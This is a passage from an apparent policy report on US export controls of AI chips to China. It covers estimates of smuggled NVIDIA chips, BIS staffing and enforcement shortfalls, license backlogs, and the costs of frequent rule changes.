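Enforcement also weakens when a control crosses borders. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three pathways by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach Chinese users. It attributes these pathways to poor enforcement and poor coordination between jurisdictions, neither of which BIS can fix by lowering the TPP limit.

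### What earlier public comment could have caught

A commenter pointed out the remote-access gap, and BIS acknowledged it three years before acting, so at least in this case officials did not lack information.

Public comment before the 2022 rule took effect might have exposed the transfer-rate gap before it did harm. Any chip designer could see that a fast processor with slow links would pass the rule's test. But the company best placed to say so was NVIDIA, which was already preparing the A800. Companies have good reason to object when a limit covers too much, but little reason to tell BIS about a gap. The warning would have had to come from a rival, a researcher or someone inside the government.

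An engineer could also have worked out from a published proposal how fast a chip with low arithmetic speed and high memory bandwidth would generate text. The subject was not obscure, since BIS had considered memory traffic in 2022 when it excluded that traffic from the transfer rate. But officials might not have acted on a warning, because they wanted some chips to remain available for sale.

Only the companies involved could have known that Sophgo's orders matched Huawei's chip, so public comment could not have revealed it. But commenters could easily have caught the foundry rule's drafting errors, such as the missing year in the transistor schedule. Here BIS accepted less accuracy to act faster, which was probably right given the known leak at TSMC.

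The subsidiary gap is the strongest argument for public comment. A trade lawyer comparing two sections of the EAR could have found the problem in an afternoon, and BIS had no need to hurry because it was loosening a rule that companies did not yet have to follow. A two-week comment period on a draft of the May 2025 announcement might have prevented a year of uncertainty.

Outsiders also foresaw the smuggling. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, July 2023) said that banned NVIDIA chips were on open sale in China and proposed targeted checks on end users. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, October 2023) examined possible routes, quantities and countermeasures. BIS could learn of these warnings without a formal comment period, but it needed people to carry out the checks.

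### How many restricted chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases and trade records. Their main estimates cover different periods and use different units. One of these units, the H100-equivalent, is the computing power of one H100 chip, measured by 8-bit arithmetic speed.

| Source | What the figure covers | Central estimate | Range |
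| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Juniewicz | Servers that China recorded from Malaysia but Malaysia did not record, 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | None given |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted NVIDIA chips that ended up in China, as of late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

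Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. For the first, it listed alleged cases of diversion, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled it up to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The blended median is close to the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails.

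The detection rate is largely guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that known cases make up between 10 and 80 percent of all diversion, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases also account for 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. In one, the Justice Department accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly says that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other, NVIDIA's audit located about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, and Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as possible diversion. NVIDIA has since visited more warehouses and said it identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the list's total falls to 171,000.

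The CNAS and Epoch AI results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI based much of its gray-market model on the CNAS one. A third estimate, published by ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure and put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Trade records provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons and the servers may not have contained restricted chips.

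The figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which measures the chips' electricity use, comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells much of its data to subscribers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on December 4, repeats the figure from an earlier article and sets out some of the public evidence. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.07 million H100s. That is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year.

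The article's evidence starts with public trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The article calls these statistics "infallible", which overstates their reliability. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a server shipped legally through Malaysia produces the same mismatch. Licensed H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and NVIDIA ships through the United States, could also add to it.

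The prices are stronger evidence. The shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than ordinary servers cost, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. Even if half of that were legal, the rest would exceed what Juniewicz found for Malaysia over two years.

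### China's own chips and its share of the total

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate would add about 3 percentage points. China's share has fallen over time, as one would expect if the controls worked, but American companies were also buying chips very fast, and the figures do not separate the two effects.

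China can also use chips it does not own. One analyst at ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Without seeing that result, a colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need and got 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's total. If so, the performance limits in 3A090 directly affect only about half of China's supply.

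China's domestic production of AI chips remains small. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 NVIDIA B300 chips in 2026, or about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million estimated for American production.

If a B300 has the same 8-bit speed as a B200, Huawei's output would equal 140,000 to 360,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2025 is equal to 480,000 H100s. China may well have obtained more computing power from smugglers in 2025 than Huawei will make in 2026, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the reverse is possible. Enforcement is therefore at least as important for BIS as the next revision of TPP.

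### Staff, inspections and the license backlog

BIS can change a threshold in a day, but exporters waited an average of 62 days for a license decision in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. These figures come from a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), which also says that BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, 20 percent fewer than its average from 2019 to 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration, but Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same problem and blames staff losses, a lack of policy direction and licensing bottlenecks. A reprint of the story, Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, puts staff turnover at nearly 20 percent and the value of delayed exports in the billions.

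A backlog of license applications can tighten a control without a new rule. If BIS takes long enough to decide a case-by-case application, the buyer goes elsewhere, as it would under a presumption of denial. The November 2026 rule will add to BIS's workload by requiring licenses for five more countries and setting a 90-day deadline for data centers already serving Chinese customers.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016, even though its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Money alone therefore doesn't explain the bureau's trouble. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

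Enforcement has fared worse than licensing. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) concluded that BIS had not done enough to enforce the controls on China and Hong Kong. BIS officers conduct post-arrival checks on less than 1 percent of the items exported there each year, and managers did not make sure that planned checks took place. The audit covers direct exports of all kinds of controlled goods, so it would not include chips diverted through other countries.

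CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit in three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. It recommended that Congress raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, as the White House had requested. It also recommended chips that could verify their own location and rewards for whistleblowers.

Policy can weaken enforcement as much as staff shortages can. BIS added 465 names to the Entity List in 2023, but Warren wrote in a July 2026 letter that the agency had added none since October 9, 2025. She also cited a Reuters report that officials had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Front companies are easy to replace, so a list loses much of its value after nine months without additions.

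Current inquiries into NVIDIA concern both enforcement and influence. *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, Axios, 2026) reported that the FBI, Congress and NVIDIA's board were investigating matters involving the company in mid-November. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials who were investigating Megaspeed, and a New York Times report that the Justice Department then took over the case. The Times also reported that Chinese intelligence had recruited a former Megaspeed executive to influence chief executive Jensen Huang's views on chip sales, though some officials dispute that description. Huang resigned on November 12, but NVIDIA had reinstated him by November 23, according to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026). The claims about influence remain allegations. A company may lawfully ask officials about an investigation, and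 the reports do not show that the contact affected the case.

### What frequent changes cost

NVIDIA's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 is the clearest cost, because the company had designed the chip to meet BIS's published limits. NVIDIA's investors can absorb such a loss, but a smaller designer might not survive it, so it may decide never to build a product near a limit.

The November 2026 rule had effects well beyond the customers it targeted. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that NVIDIA told its AI server manufacturers to stop sending the servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that existing orders will not ship, and banks have paused lending for related projects. Some of these projects probably involved the rentals that BIS wanted to stop. Others may have had no Chinese customers, but their owners had only four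 days' notice after the rule's release.

Companies also have to relearn the rules each time they change. Since 2022, a chip exporter has had to apply a transfer-rate test, replace it with tests for TPP and density, add one for memory, prepare for country quotas, disregard them, and find out which parts of the abandoned quota rule still applied. Technology exporters surveyed in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* report longer license reviews and less information about where their applications stand. Large companies can hire lawyers to keep up, but small ones may turn down foreign orders, even legal ones.

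The loss of trust among allies is harder to measure. BIS ranked US allies in the AI Diffusion Rule, then dropped the rule without a replacement. A government that had changed its laws to qualify for better treatment would have wasted the effort. Washington needs allied governments to inspect shipments, investigate front companies and adopt matching controls, and they have less reason to do so if the US may drop its own rule within months.

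BIS can loosen a control as easily as it can tighten one. In September 2025 it applied the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates as well, which would have made it harder to use a subsidiary as a front. It published a one-year suspension of that rule 43 days later (BIS, 2025) and has since extended the suspension. In July 2026, according to Warren, a change in the United Arab Emirates' status gave the Emirati company G42 access to advanced chips without a license, despite concerns about diversion to China.

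Export controls that are too loose are harder to correct than ones that are too strict. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts too much, it can lift the restriction and sales can resume, although some customers will have left. But it cannot get back chips that have already been exported. Even if BIS restored the presumption of denial for the H200 tomorrow, the chips NVIDIA has already delivered would keep running in Chinese data centers for years.
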